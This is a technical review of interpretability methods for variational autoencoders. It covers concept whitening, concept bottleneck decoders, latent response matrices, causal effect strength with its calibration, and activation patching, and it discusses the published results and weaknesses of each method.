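The main tests used classifiers for Places365, a collection of scene photographs. The concepts were objects such as "airplane" and "bed", with examples cropped from another image collection. Chen and colleagues started from trained networks, replaced one normalisation layer with concept whitening, and trained for one more epoch. The table shows how often the classifiers' top answer was correct, averaged over different layers and sets of three concepts.

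| Network | Original | With concept whitening |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 53.6% | 53.3% |
| ResNet18 | 54.5% | 53.9% |
| ResNet50 | 54.7% | 54.9% |
| DenseNet161 | 55.3% | 55.5% |

Concept whitening lowered accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points. In ResNet18, going from three to nine concepts lowered accuracy by less than 0.5 points. Accuracy rose slightly in the larger networks, but this is weak evidence of an improvement because these networks also had an extra epoch of training.

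What the axes showed depended on depth. In the second layer of ResNet18, the images with the highest values on the "airplane" axis mostly had a white or grey object on a blue background. The "bed" axis favoured warm colours, and the "person" axis favoured dark backgrounds with vertical streaks of light. In the sixteenth layer, the top images showed the actual objects. The AUROC, or AUC, for ranking examples of the concept above other images rose accordingly:

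| Concept | Layer 2 | Layer 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 0.818 | 0.993 |
| Bed | 0.692 | 0.906 |
| Person | 0.757 | 0.966 |

The descriptions of the shallow layer depend partly on how one turns a feature map into a score. With a plain average, the "person" axis responded more strongly to dense textures than to streaks of light. With the maximum, the "bed" axis seemed to respond to boundaries between colours.

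The researchers also traced single images through the layers. A photograph of a blue bed ranked higher on "airplane" than on "bed" in early layers, and the order reversed in later ones. However, they whitened one layer at a time, so each layer's ranking comes from a differently modified network. Together the rankings suggest how a concept develops with depth, but they don't show the computation of a single network.

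In ResNet18, concept whitening separated concepts more than training with concept labels alone. Separation was measured as the cosine similarity between images of different concepts divided by the similarity between images of the same concept, so a lower ratio means better separation. The ratio averaged 0.94 in a standard network, 0.85 in one trained to classify the concepts in the same layer, and 0.35 with concept whitening.

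Axes without a label can also be informative. In a classifier for malignant skin lesions, the researchers measured the importance of each axis by shuffling its values across images and recording how much the loss rose. The axis for patients under 20 had almost no effect, while the axis for lesions of at least 10 mm was more important than most. The most important of the 512 axes had no label, but it seemed to respond to the borders of lesions, which doctors also use in diagnosis.

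### Why the layer need not lose expressive power

If a linear layer follows directly, it can undo concept whitening exactly. Let the original next layer compute Vx + b. Since x = W⁻¹Qx′ + μ, a layer with the following weights and bias gives the same result from the transformed activations:

V′ = VW⁻¹Q and b′ = b + Vμ

In the example, the next layer adds the two note counts, so V = (1, 1) and b = 0. The inverse of W is [2, 1; 1, 2], which gives V′ = (4.24, 0) and b′ = 10. For measure A, the result is 4.24 × 1.41 + 10 = 16, the correct number of notes.

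Whitening requires every direction in the layer to have some variance. If two units are always equal, or one is always zero, the covariance matrix can't be inverted, so implementations usually add a small constant to the variances. A convolution can undo the transform too, except near the edges of the image, where the zeros used as padding represent a different value after centring.

The argument also fails if a nonlinear function comes between the whitening and the next linear step. Image classifiers commonly set negative values to zero straight after normalisation, and no later layer can recover those values. The accuracy losses in the experiments were small, but the algebra does not guarantee this. In a VAE, whitening after the nonlinear function and before the next linear step keeps the exact guarantee.

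The same freedom limits what the axes explain. The next layer in the example uses only the density axis, but another network could mix all the axes in its first step. Naming the axes makes a layer easier to read, but it doesn't force the rest of the network to compute with one concept at a time.

### Adapting the method to a VAE

The first requirement is labelled examples. These are easy to produce for MeasureVAE because software can calculate its four musical attributes from the notes. Genres and moods would need human labels.

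The original method uses only examples that have the concept, which suits objects better than quantities. One could take the densest quarter of the measures as examples of "dense", but this ignores differences among the rest. A simple alternative is to scale the attribute to mean 0 and variance 1, call its value for measure i aᵢ, and choose the axis q that maximises

(1/n) Σ aᵢ q · W(xᵢ − μ)

Since the axis also has mean 0 and variance 1, this is the correlation between the axis and the attribute.

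Next, one has to replace the classification loss. Chen and colleagues note that any differentiable loss will do, so one can use the negative of the evidence lower bound. One should then report the reconstruction and KL terms separately, because their total could stay the same while the model sends less information through the bottleneck and reconstructs less accurately.

In a decoder layer, sampling noise changes the activations even when the input stays the same. Decoding from the latent means while updating Q avoids this. The labels should also describe what the decoder produces. If the decoder reconstructs a twelve-note measure with only eight notes, its activations should count as an example of eight notes.

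Recurrent layers are harder to whiten. Each recurrent layer in MeasureVAE's encoder produces 1,024 activations for each of the 24 symbols in a measure. One can treat each symbol as a separate data point, like a position in an image, and whiten the 1,024 units. But a batch of 64 measures then gives 1,536 data points, only 1.5 times the number of units, and neighbouring symbols are likely to have similar activations. The covariance estimate would be poor, so training would need larger batches or statistics averaged over several batches.

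The safest place for the new layer is between the two recurrent layers, where the second layer's input weights can undo the transform. Whitening the state that a layer passes from one symbol to the next is riskier. Many recurrent designs carry part of each unit's old value forward separately, so rotating the units changes what the layer can compute.

A whole-measure attribute such as density also requires combining 24 activations into one score. The final states of the layer's forward and backward halves may be a better basis for that score than an average over the symbols, because each half has processed the whole measure only at its last step.

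In the dSprites network from the first section, the third encoder layer is a good first layer to whiten because it has only 128 feature maps and feeds directly into the bottleneck. The first decoder layer is its counterpart. Whitening one layer per model, always starting from the same trained VAE, would show how well each concept aligns with its axis at each depth while keeping the latent dimensions roughly comparable across models.

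In MeasureVAE's decoder, one could train an axis of the beat network's output to represent the number of notes in the current beat, using labels calculated from the decoder's output. If the axis aligned well, the beat network would at least represent this number before the tick network places the notes. If it aligned only with the density of the whole measure, this would favour the other possibility raised earlier, that the beat network sends a general signal. Either result would need a similar axis in an untrained decoder as a baseline.

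### Correlated concepts on uncorrelated axes

Whitening causes a problem when the concepts are correlated. Note density and rhythmic complexity may well be correlated, since a measure with only one or two notes offers few opportunities for syncopation.

Let d be density and r be rhythmic complexity, both scaled to mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.8. If each axis matched its concept perfectly, the axes would also have a correlation of 0.8, which whitening forbids. For normally distributed attributes, the best compromise is

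density axis = 1.49d − 0.75r

complexity axis = 1.49r − 0.75d

Two measures with the same high density (d = 1) have different values on the density axis if one has average complexity (r = 0, value 1.49) and the other has high complexity (r = 1, value 0.75). Someone reading the axis would conclude that the more complex measure has fewer notes, although both have the same number.

Each axis has a correlation of 0.89 with its own concept and 0.45 with the other. Adding units to the layer does not help, because the two axes conflict with each other. The problem is much smaller for weakly correlated concepts. If the correlation between the concepts is 0.3, the figures are 0.99 and 0.15, so it makes sense to calculate the correlations in the training data before choosing concepts.

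Chen and colleagues acknowledge that full decorrelation may be too strict for concepts such as "airplane" and "sky". They suggest grouping related concepts into topics and allowing correlations only within a topic. For music, density and complexity could share a "rhythm" group, and note range and interval jump could share a "pitch" group.

Other papers relax the method in different ways. *Hierarchical Semantic Tree Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Classification* (2023) adds a constraint that preserves relations between parent and child concepts. This suits categories such as "animal" and "dog", but not density and complexity, because neither of those is a kind of the other. *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calculates the whitening matrix iteratively and can stop early, for example after two steps, to leave some correlation. With the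 standard version of this calculation, two steps would reduce the example's correlation of 0.8 to about 0.42.

The simplest solution is to align one concept per model. The density axis can then match density perfectly if the layer represents density linearly. The other axes hold only what is uncorrelated with density, so studying complexity would require a second model.

Decorrelation is also a poor standard for judging the result. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation*, point out that concept labels in real data are often correlated, for example in a widely used set of bird photographs. Their impurity score compares how well a concept's representation predicts the other concepts with how well its true label predicts them. If the true density label predicts complexity with an AUC of 0.8, a pure density axis should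 also reach about 0.8. An AUC of 0.95 would mean that the axis contains extra information about complexity, and an AUC of 0.6 would mean that it has lost information about density.

### Information left on the wrong axis

Even with unrelated concepts and uncorrelated axes, one axis can carry information about a concept assigned to another. For example, suppose the imbalance between the two halves of a measure is equally often −2, 0 or 2. The imbalance is then uncorrelated with its square, but it still determines the square, and therefore whether the measure is uneven.

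Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, tested for such leakage in a network that classified handwritten digits from 1 to 6 as below 4 or not. They aligned one axis with "is a 1" and another with "is a 2", and left six axes unlabeled. In most runs, only one of the two concepts aligned well, with an AUC above 0.8.

They then examined a run in which both concepts had an AUC above 0.9. A small network that received the feature map of any single axis could identify 1s, 2s or 3s with over 95% accuracy. Each digit makes up roughly a sixth of the data, so always answering "no" would be right about 83% of the time, but the leakage is still large. The usual AUC does not reveal this leakage because it reduces each map to a single number, while later layers receive the whole map.

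The final weights were also misleading. Being a 1 and being a 2 are equally good evidence that a digit is below 4, but the weights on their axes were 0.874 and 0.056. For a convolutional VAE, it would therefore be wise to check whether probes trained on the full feature map of each named axis can also predict other concepts.

### Applications so far

No published study up to late 2026 appears to have applied concept whitening to the inner layers of a VAE, so the proposal for MeasureVAE remains untested. Studies have applied concept whitening to other kinds of model. *Deep Interpretable Models of Theory of Mind* (2021) uses it in a model that infers the mental states of others, and *Interpretable Graph Neural Networks for Classifying Structure and Magnetism in Delafossite Compounds* (2025) applies it to the second-to-last layer of a network that classifies crystals.

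*Disentangling Latent Factors of Variational Auto-Encoder with Whitening* (2018) is the closest work on VAEs. It whitens the latent values without aligning them to named concepts. On handwritten digits, varying a latent dimension changed both circle size and line thickness in an ordinary VAE, but only circle size after whitening. This evidence comes from comparing example images and covers only the bottleneck. Whitening a bottleneck also has a specific risk, because it would scale up the tiny variations in the means of collapsed dimensions to match the variance of the means of active dimensions.

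### Concept bottleneck layers built into a decoder

In generative models, there is more evidence for concept bottleneck layers than for concept whitening. A concept bottleneck layer predicts a set of named concepts and passes the predictions to the rest of the network. Ismail, Adebayo and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Generative Models*, used one as the first layer of a VAE's decoder.

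For each concept, this layer computes one vector for "present" (w⁺), one for "absent" (w⁻) and a probability c that the concept is present. The decoder receives the mixture

w = c × w⁺ + (1 − c) × w⁻

With w⁺ = (2, 0), w⁻ = (0, 1) and c = 0.75, the mixture is (1.5, 0.25). To remove the concept, a user sets c to 0, and the decoder receives (0, 1). Another vector holds everything the named concepts don't cover, such as the background of a face photograph. *Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design* (2024) includes an unnamed part for the same reason.

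Training adds two terms to the usual VAE loss. One penalises wrong concept predictions, so, unlike in concept whitening, the labels train the network's weights directly. The other encourages the unnamed vector to be at right angles to the concept vectors. Vectors at right angles can still hold the same information. For example, a concept vector (c, 0) and an unnamed vector (0, c) are at right angles, but both contain c.

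To test control over a concept, the researchers generated images in which a classifier did not detect the concept, switched the concept on, and counted how often the classifier then detected it. They compared the VAE with a conditional VAE, which receives the concept labels as extra input.

| Data | Conditional VAE | VAE with concept bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Birds, 10 concepts | 1.2% | 10.7% |
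| Faces, 8 concepts | 5.9% | 16.3% |
| Faces, 40 concepts | 5.3% | 15.5% |

The concept bottleneck did much better, but its interventions still failed more than 80% of the time. Its face images were about as good as an ordinary VAE's, with an FID of 8.2 compared with 8.4 (lower is better). In a related image generator, removing the unnamed vector reduced the success rate from 25.6% to 16.5% and made the images much worse.

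Ismail and colleagues also interpret the concepts with the highest probabilities as the most important for an image, but a high probability shows only that the layer predicts a concept. The decoder may get the relevant information from the unnamed vector or from leakage through other concepts, which the researchers acknowledge as a limitation.

Mahinpei and colleagues show how much information can leak through such predictions. They trained a network to predict two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", though neither digit appeared in the training or test images. The correct answer for both concepts was always "no", but small differences between the predicted probabilities still carried enough information about the images for a second network to tell odd digits from even ones with 69% accuracy.

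### Adding concepts after training

Labelling data takes a lot of work and training a generator from scratch takes a lot of compute, so some methods add concepts to a generator that is already trained. A concept controller is a network that predicts concepts from the generator's latent values. To switch a concept on, it searches for a small change to the latent values that moves its prediction towards the target, and the unchanged decoder then produces the output. This is essentially a probe combined with a search at the bottleneck, so it reveals nothing about the decoder's inner layers.

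*Interpretable and Steerable Molecular Graph Generation using Concept Bottlenecks* (Balaji, Kumar and Varshney, 2026) compared the two approaches in a VAE that generates small molecules. Each concept was the presence of a particular chemical structure, such as a type of ring. The paper used sets of 10 and 35 concepts, plus a less correlated set of each size. The table shows how often switching on a concept worked and, in brackets, the share of other concepts that stayed the same.

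| Concepts | Conditional VAE | Built-in bottleneck | Controller added later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16% (78%) | 32% (55%) | 19% (67%) |
| 10, less correlated | 25% (75%) | 32% (63%) | 20% (68%) |
| 35 | 15% (79%) | 18% (71%) | 19% (68%) |
| 35, less correlated | 15% (79%) | 14% (73%) | 13% (71%) |

The built-in layer was clearly better than the conditional VAE at switching on the target concept only when there were 10 concepts, and it always changed more of the other concepts. Choosing less correlated concepts reduced these unwanted changes. The built-in layer also brought the generated molecules closer to the real ones overall, lowering a distance score from 6.60 to between 4.49 and 6.14. Balaji and colleagues suspect that leakage explains the weak control, and plan to replace their simple concept layer with the two-vector design.

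Some edits also fail because changing one concept alone may describe a molecule that cannot exist. The researchers therefore changed other concepts where necessary, choosing the nearest combination found in the training data. With the original set of 35 concepts, this raised the built-in layer's success rate from 18% to 32%, although only 49% of the other concepts then stayed as intended. It lowered the controller's rate from 19% to 9%. Music would have the same problem of incompatible concepts if someone asked for a measure with very few notes and very high rhythmic complexity.

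*Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds named concepts to a sparse autoencoder and discards some of its existing features. In an image generator, this raised two control scores only slightly, from 0.642 to 0.659 and from 0.654 to 0.664. One interpretability score rose proportionally more than either control score, from 0.058 to 0.092.

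## How the decoder responds to each latent dimension

Concept whitening changes a network before anyone studies it. To study a trained decoder as it is, one can change a single latent value and observe the effect. In a latent traversal, a person judges the effect informally by looking at a row of images. Two newer approaches instead produce a number for each dimension. One re-encodes the decoder's output and measures changes in the latent values, and the other measures the change in the output directly.

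### Decoding and encoding again

A latent vector z goes through the decoder, and the resulting image goes back through the encoder, which gives a new latent vector h(z). Leeb, Bauer and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Latent Space of Autoencoders with Interventional Assays*, call this the latent response. To test dimension j, they replace its value with a new random draw, keep the other values, and compare the responses before and after. Their latent response matrix records how far each dimension k moves:

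Mⱼₖ² = ½ E[(hₖ(z with zⱼ replaced) − hₖ(z))²]

If dimension j carries information and the model recovers it perfectly, the two responses differ as much as two independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The mean square of that difference is 2, so Mⱼⱼ is 1. If the decoder ignores the dimension, the image stays the same and Mⱼⱼ is 0, which is how posterior collapse appears in the matrix. Computing the matrix doesn't require labels.

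The other entries show which dimensions move without being changed directly. Suppose a model stores orientation as a point on a ring in two latent dimensions, so that 0 and 360 degrees coincide. The point (0.6, 0.8) lies on the ring, but replacing its first value with −0.8 gives (−0.8, 0.8), which lies outside it. If the decoder draws the nearest orientation on the ring, the encoder returns about (−0.71, 0.71), so the second dimension has moved too. When two dimensions affect each other like this, it makes sense to interpret them together. In a β-VAE that Leeb and colleagues trained on 3DShapes with 24 latent dimensions, dimensions 16 and 22 jointly encoded the floor colour, in separate clusters.

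The effect can also go one way. In the same model, replacing dimension 20 changed dimension 4, but not the reverse. DCI had linked dimension 4 to the scale of the object. The researchers then restricted the replacement values to those from images that differ in only one factor, and found that dimension 20 was the one that mainly controlled scale and that dimension 4 was only correlated with it.

In one causal graph, dimension 20 is a parent of dimension 4. The arrow means that changing dimension 20 changes the decoded image, and the encoder then assigns that image a different value of dimension 4. Dimension 20 cannot alter dimension 4 inside the decoder, because the decoder receives all latent values at once.

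The causal disentanglement score summarises how well a model separates factors. It adds up each dimension's largest response to any factor, divides by the sum of all responses, and rescales the result to run from 0 to 1. On 3DShapes with 12 latent dimensions, the score rose from 0.44 to 0.71 as β went from 1 to 8, while DCI disentanglement rose from 0.30 to 0.66. But on MPI3D, which contains images of objects that vary in seven factors, one model scored 1 with a DCI of only 0.13. Collapse may explain this. If only one dimension still responds, and only to size, the score is 1 even though no dimension responds to the other six factors.

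A latent response depends on the encoder as well as the decoder. Leeb and colleagues identify two sources of error: the encoder may misread images unlike its training data, and the decoder may fail to filter out noise in the latent values. The response also misses changes that the encoder cannot detect. *FlexCausal* (2026), a later method, uses the same cycle of decoding and re-encoding during training. Under this method, re-encoding should recover the changed value, variables downstream of it should change as a causal graph predicts, and the rest should stay constant.

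### Measuring the change in the output

In the image study by Roy and colleagues, whose dSprites network was the example in the first section, the main measure covers the bottleneck and the output but not the encoder. The researchers also intervened on inputs and encoder layers. They trained six kinds of VAE (the standard model and the five variants from that section) on dSprites, 3DShapes, MPI3D, CelebA and SmallNORB. They trained each combination from three random starting points, for a total of 90 runs of 30 epochs each. Every continuous model had ten latent dimensions.

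They call it causal effect strength (CES). For dimension i,

CES(i) = E[‖D(z) − D(z with zᵢ replaced)‖²]

where D is the decoder and the average runs over the data. The formula uses one fixed replacement value, but the paper also describes a sweep from −3 to 3, so anyone repeating the measurement should state which they used.

In the earlier example of a linear decoder with outputs 4x + y, −3x + y and 5x − y, raising x by 1 gives a total squared change of 50 in the outputs, while raising y by 1 gives only 3.

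In images, CES depends heavily on how many pixels change when a concept changes. For example, suppose a white 10×10 square sits on a black background. Enlarging it to 12×12 changes 44 pixels, and moving it sideways by 5 pixels changes 100. Moving it by either 10 or 30 pixels changes 200, because in both cases the old and new squares don't overlap. A dimension with a higher CES is therefore not necessarily more important to the model. *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning* (2019) also points out that changing a sprite's position typically affects more pixels than changing its size.

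A second measure, intervention specificity, describes how concentrated the change is. Let pᵢ be the share of the total squared change that falls on each pixel, and H its entropy. Then

S(i) = 1 / (H(pᵢ) + ε)

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With natural logarithms, a change spread evenly over 4 pixels has an entropy of 1.39 and a specificity of 0.72. Spread over all 4,096 pixels, it has a specificity of 0.12. The standard VAE scored 0.19 on dSprites, about what an even change over 190 pixels would give.

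Roy and colleagues suggest that higher specificity indicates more meaningful encoding, but high specificity means only that a dimension affects a small region, which may involve more than one concept. A dimension that changes only the floor colour in 3DShapes controls one concept, yet its specificity is low because the floor fills much of the picture. A dimension that alters both the shape and the scale of a small sprite could score higher.

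### How a stronger KL penalty changes the effects

On dSprites, the researchers trained β-VAEs with five penalty strengths and averaged CES over the ten dimensions.

| β | CES | DCI disentanglement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.1 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 7.0 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 4.8 | 0.47 |
| 8 | 3.7 | 0.38 |
| 16 | 3.1 | 0.57 |

CES fell at every step, while DCI rose overall but dropped between β = 4 and β = 8. Each row comes from a single run, so the DCI trend is less reliable. Over three runs at β = 4, DCI ranged from 0.157 to 0.471, and the sweep uses the highest value. The fall in CES is more trustworthy because CES generally varied less between runs. In FactorVAE, by contrast, raising the penalty weight from 10 to 80 left both scores almost unchanged.

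Kumar and Poole (2020), in *On Implicit Regularization in β-VAEs*, offer a way to understand the fall. Let J be the length of the decoder's Jacobian column for one dimension, which measures how steeply the output responds to it. For normally distributed outputs, and if the dimensions affect the output in perpendicular directions, the best noise variance is approximately

σ² = 1 / (1 + J²/β)

and the response adds a cost of (β/2) log(1 + J²/β) to the training objective. With J² = 99 and β = 1, the best standard deviation is 0.10 and the cost is 2.3. With the same J and β = 16, they are 0.37 and 15.8. A steep response becomes much more expensive, so training has a reason to flatten it. The dSprites decoder outputs probabilities for black and white pixels, so the formula is a guide to the direction of the effect and not its size.

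Roy and colleagues put more weight on how whole dimensions are suppressed. They argue that a strong penalty suppresses some dimensions, which lowers average CES, and makes the others specialise, which raises DCI. Their results only partly support this. In one dSprites run with β = 4, CES ranged from 1.06 to 8.40 across dimensions, compared with 4.60 to 10.49 in a standard VAE. The effects became more uneven, but all ten dimensions still had a CES above 1, the study's cut-off for an active dimension.

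The results on the other datasets are mixed. The table compares results from a standard VAE and a β-VAE at β = 4, averaged over three runs.

| Dataset | CES, standard | CES, β-VAE | DCI, standard | DCI, β-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 8.2 | 5.0 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| 3DShapes | 22.8 | 18.8 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| CelebA | 15.9 | 14.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| SmallNORB | 3.4 | 2.4 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| MPI3D | 4.7 | 2.6 | no usable value | no usable value |

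CES fell on every dataset, but DCI rose on only two. Across the continuous models within each dataset, the correlation between CES and DCI was −0.95 on dSprites and −0.98 on 3DShapes, both statistically significant. It was positive but not significant on CelebA (0.18) and SmallNORB (0.49), and idle dimensions made DCI unusable on MPI3D. The trade-off therefore appeared on two of the four datasets where DCI was usable. The paper's conclusion nevertheless says the results are the same for all five.

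Even the two significant correlations are based on very few points. On dSprites, leaving out the β-VAE weakens the correlation calculated from the published averages to −0.42. On 3DShapes, the averages give −0.98 only without DIP-VAE-II, one of whose runs had an infinite DCI; including its other two runs gives −0.92. These results suggest that raising β tends to weaken the decoder's response, sometimes with better disentanglement.

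The study proposes that a strong penalty hurts when the data have nearly as many factors as the model has latent dimensions. MPI3D, with seven factors, fits this explanation, but DCI also fell on SmallNORB, which has only five, like dSprites. The number of active dimensions is also hard to compare across datasets. The β-VAE had seven on SmallNORB and ten on 3DShapes, but effects on SmallNORB are generally so much smaller that a fixed cut-off of 1 excludes dimensions there more easily.

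### Discrete latent values

VQ-VAE had by far the lowest CES on dSprites, 0.166, although it reconstructed images better than any other model. Its decoder clearly depends on the bottleneck, so the low score results from a flaw in the measurement.

The decoder receives only codebook entries. Suppose there are two, (0, 0) and (4, 0), and the encoder outputs (0, 0). Changing the first value to 1.5 has no effect, because (0, 0) is still the nearest entry. Changing it to 2.5 selects (4, 0), and the output may change completely. CES therefore depends on how far apart the entries are compared with the range of the sweep, and it can be zero even for a very important dimension.

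On dSprites, only one of the ten dimensions had a CES above 1, at 1.12. Specificity exceeded 200,000, a sign that the formula fails when a change is confined to almost no pixels, because the entropy is then near zero and the tiny constant ε determines the result.

Roy and colleagues describe VQ-VAE's CES as nearly zero on every dataset, but it was 9.4 on 3DShapes, where all ten dimensions counted as active. The sweep must have crossed boundaries between codebook entries on that dataset. Roy and colleagues propose replacing one codebook entry with another and measuring the change in the output, which would test values the decoder can receive.

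### Calibrating the size of the change

A fixed sweep can also mislead in continuous models if real data produce a much narrower range of latent values. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) address this in *Posterior-Calibrated Causal Circuits in Variational Autoencoders*, a study of tabular data. They trained five kinds of VAE, all of the earlier ones except VQ-VAE, on dSprites and four tables covering adult income, credit default, bank marketing and wine quality. They ran each combination three times, for 75 runs in total. The networks were fully connected, again with ten latent dimensions, and trained for up to 200 epochs.

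Their new version of CES sweeps each dimension over three effective standard deviations on either side of its mean, in 51 steps. The effective standard deviation is either the standard deviation of the latent means across the data or the typical standard deviation that the encoder outputs for a single input, whichever is larger. At each step, they average the absolute change over all outputs.

This average replaces the squared total used in the image study, so CES values are not comparable between the two studies. On dSprites, a standard VAE had a CES of 8.2 in the image study and 0.168 in the tabular study. The formula for specificity also appears to have changed, because the tabular study's dSprites values are about 0.04, which is below the minimum that the earlier formula allows for 4,096 pixels unless ε is large.

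For example, suppose a dimension has a mean of 0 and an effective spread of 0.1, and a change of 1 in its value changes each output by 0.2 on average. Values spread evenly from −3 to 3 lie 1.5 from zero on average, so the fixed sweep gives a score of 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.30. The calibrated sweep runs from −0.3 to 0.3 and gives 0.03. Roy and colleagues prove that for a locally linear decoder, the ratio of the calibrated score to the fixed score is approximately the effective spread, so the fixed sweep overstates this dimension's effect tenfold. If the scores used squared changes, it would overstate the effect a hundredfold.

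Testing such a dimension at 3 seems unreasonable, since with a variance of 0.01, 3 is 30 standard deviations from the mean. (The paper gives 300, apparently because it divides by the variance instead of the standard deviation.) A real decoder is also nonlinear, so its output that far from the data could be almost anything.

### When a tenfold correction should occur

Roy and colleagues say that an effective spread of about 0.1 is common under strong KL regularisation. This would be surprising in a well-trained model, because the encoder's distributions, pooled over all inputs, should match the prior, which has a variance of 1 in every dimension. *A survey on Variational Autoencoders from a GreenAI perspective* (2021) recommends testing this by checking that the variance of the means plus the average of the encoder's variances equals 1.

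If two quantities add up to 1, the larger is at least 0.5. The effective spread should therefore be at least √0.5, or about 0.71, and calibration should lower CES by at most a factor of 1.4. The bound is slightly looser if the encoder's variance differs a lot between inputs, because the study averages the logarithms of the variances.

| Type of dimension | Variance of means | Average encoder variance | Effective spread |
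|---|---|---|---|
| Precise and informative | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Evenly split | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Collapsed | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Needs a tenfold correction | at most 0.01 | at most 0.01 | 0.1 |

The dimension in the first row has an encoder standard deviation of 0.1, but its means vary widely across inputs, so a sweep from −3 to 3 covers roughly the range that real inputs occupy. Narrow distributions for single inputs are normal. Both the low-noise and the collapsed dimensions that Rolínek and colleagues describe have an effective spread close to 1.

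The dimension in the last row has a pooled variance of at most 0.02 instead of 1, which the KL term should discourage. With both variances at 0.01, the average KL is 1.81 nats. If all the latent values are multiplied by 7.07 and the decoder divides by the same number, the output doesn't change, but both variances rise to 0.5 and the average KL falls to 0.35 nats. A larger β makes this change reduce the loss by more, so a strong penalty should make very narrow dimensions rarer.

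*Distribution Matching in Variational Inference* (2018) found mismatches with the prior in VAEs trained on several image datasets, and *Matching Aggregate Posteriors in the Variational Autoencoder* (Saha, Joshi and Whitaker, 2023) describes pooled distributions with holes and clusters. However, a distribution with holes can still have a variance of 1, and calibration would then hardly change CES. A tenfold correction therefore suggests a specific problem with the dimension's scale, such as incomplete training, and is worth investigating before interpreting the score. Calibration is still a sensible precaution, and it would help if studies reported each dimension's effective spread next to its CES.

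### Collapse on tabular data

With calibrated CES, the β-VAE (β = 4) looked much worse on tabular data than on images. The table shows average CES and mean squared reconstruction error.

| Dataset | CES, standard | CES, β-VAE | Error, standard | Error, β-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 0.078 | 0.0003 | 0.477 | 0.951 |
| Credit default | 0.160 | 0.087 | 0.246 | 0.523 |
| Bank marketing | 0.130 | 0.029 | 0.297 | 0.791 |
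| Wine quality | 0.173 | 0.056 | 0.361 | 0.867 |
| dSprites | 0.168 | 0.133 | 0.246 | 0.260 |

On the Adult data, CES fell by a factor of 260, so changing any latent value had almost no effect. The reconstruction error was also nearly identical in all three runs, as expected if the decoder returned almost the same record for every input. This looks like posterior collapse of the whole bottleneck, which the average KL of each dimension would also show. Roy and colleagues suggest that table columns are less redundant than neighbouring pixels, so the same penalty removes more necessary information. They tested only β = 4, so the collapse may not occur at lower values.

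The table also shows that CES falls as reconstruction error rises. Across all 75 models, the correlation was −0.886, so error linearly accounts for about 78% of the variance in CES. CES may therefore mostly measure how well a model reconstructs its data.

Roy and colleagues reply that poor reconstruction is the mechanism, not a confound. A strong KL penalty limits how much information the bottleneck can carry, which worsens reconstruction, and a decoder that has learned little from its latent values responds little when they change. They also point to models with similar reconstruction errors but different CES. On the credit data, the standard VAE, FactorVAE and DIP-VAE-II had errors of about 0.25 and CES values of 0.160, 0.157 and 0.183. The ranking of the architectures stayed the same when the researchers statistically controlled for reconstruction error, although the differences shrank.

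One part of the reply is weaker than it seems because it relies on comparisons that pooled all five datasets. It attributes nine of the study's eleven significant comparisons between architectures to CES differences on dSprites, where all models had similar errors. On dSprites alone, CES did vary from 0.124 to 0.168, and the model with the lowest CES had the highest error.

The proposed mechanism is plausible, but a decoder trained on squared error also gives a more basic reason to expect the correlation. If such a decoder makes the best possible predictions, the variance of a feature equals the variance of the decoder's output plus the mean squared error. For a feature with a variance of 1, an error of 0.95 leaves an output variance of 0.05, while an error of 0.25 leaves 0.75. The output varies only because the latent values vary, so a model with a large error usually has a low average CES.

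Average CES therefore adds little information beyond reconstruction error when models differ a lot in quality. The differences between dimensions are more informative, because one model can concentrate its effects in a few dimensions while another with the same error spreads them over all ten. Comparing models with matched errors would make these differences easier to interpret.

The tabular study also tested whether its measures predict how useful the latent values are for classification. Specificity had the strongest correlation with AUC (0.46) and was negatively correlated with robustness (−0.54). These correlations pool all 75 models, so differences between datasets could produce them. Pooling was misleading in the image study, where CES and DCI had a correlation of +0.53 across all datasets but strong negative correlations within dSprites and 3DShapes.

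### What happens between the latent value and the output

CES, like a latent traversal, treats the decoder as a single block, so it could not show whether MeasureVAE's beat network or its tick network sets the number of notes.

A dimension can have a low CES even when the decoder's inner layers respond to it. Suppose a latent value z sets two hidden units to 3z each, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. Both units respond strongly to z, but the output doesn't change, so CES is zero, just as it is for a collapsed dimension. Exact cancellation is unlikely in a trained network, but partial cancellation would make a dimension look less active than it is inside the decoder.

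Changing one dimension at a time also misses some of the ways layers combine them. Suppose an output is max(0, x + y − 3), where x and y are latent dimensions that both equal 1. Raising either to 2 leaves the output at 0, but raising both to 2 gives 1. Testing each change separately would suggest that neither dimension matters. Averaging over many inputs helps, because some will already have a high x or y, but the average cannot show that the effect of one dimension depends on the other.

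A simple extension would be to record the activations of every decoder layer during the same sweep. Since the layers differ in size, one would have to divide each layer's change by its usual variation across inputs. The results could show, for example, that position and scale affect mostly separate units in the first decoder layer but the same units in the second. They would not show which of those units the later layers rely on.

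## Replacing a layer's activations to locate computation

Recording every decoder layer during a latent sweep shows which units respond, but not whether later layers use those responses. Activation patching tests this by copying activations from a run on one input into a run on another and checking how the output changes. *PatchLens* (2026) explains in an introduction for non-experts that this takes three passes through the network, an ordinary pass for each input and a third with the copied activations.

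### Patching an encoder or a decoder

To find out how the dSprites encoder computes scale, one could proceed as follows:

1. Choose two images, a source and a target, that differ only in scale.
2. Run the source through the encoder and save the activations of one layer.
3. Run the target and record its latent means.
4. Run the target again, overwrite a chosen set C of units in that layer with the saved values, and let the later layers compute as usual.
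5. Measure how far the latent means have moved towards those of the source.

Let F be the encoder up to and including the chosen layer, and G the rest, so that μ(x) = G(F(x)). The patched run computes

μ_patched = G(F(target) with the units in C taken from F(source))

For a decoder, the two inputs are latent vectors. As with concept activation vectors, the experimenter measures an attribute of the output image and either keeps the noise fixed or uses the latent means.

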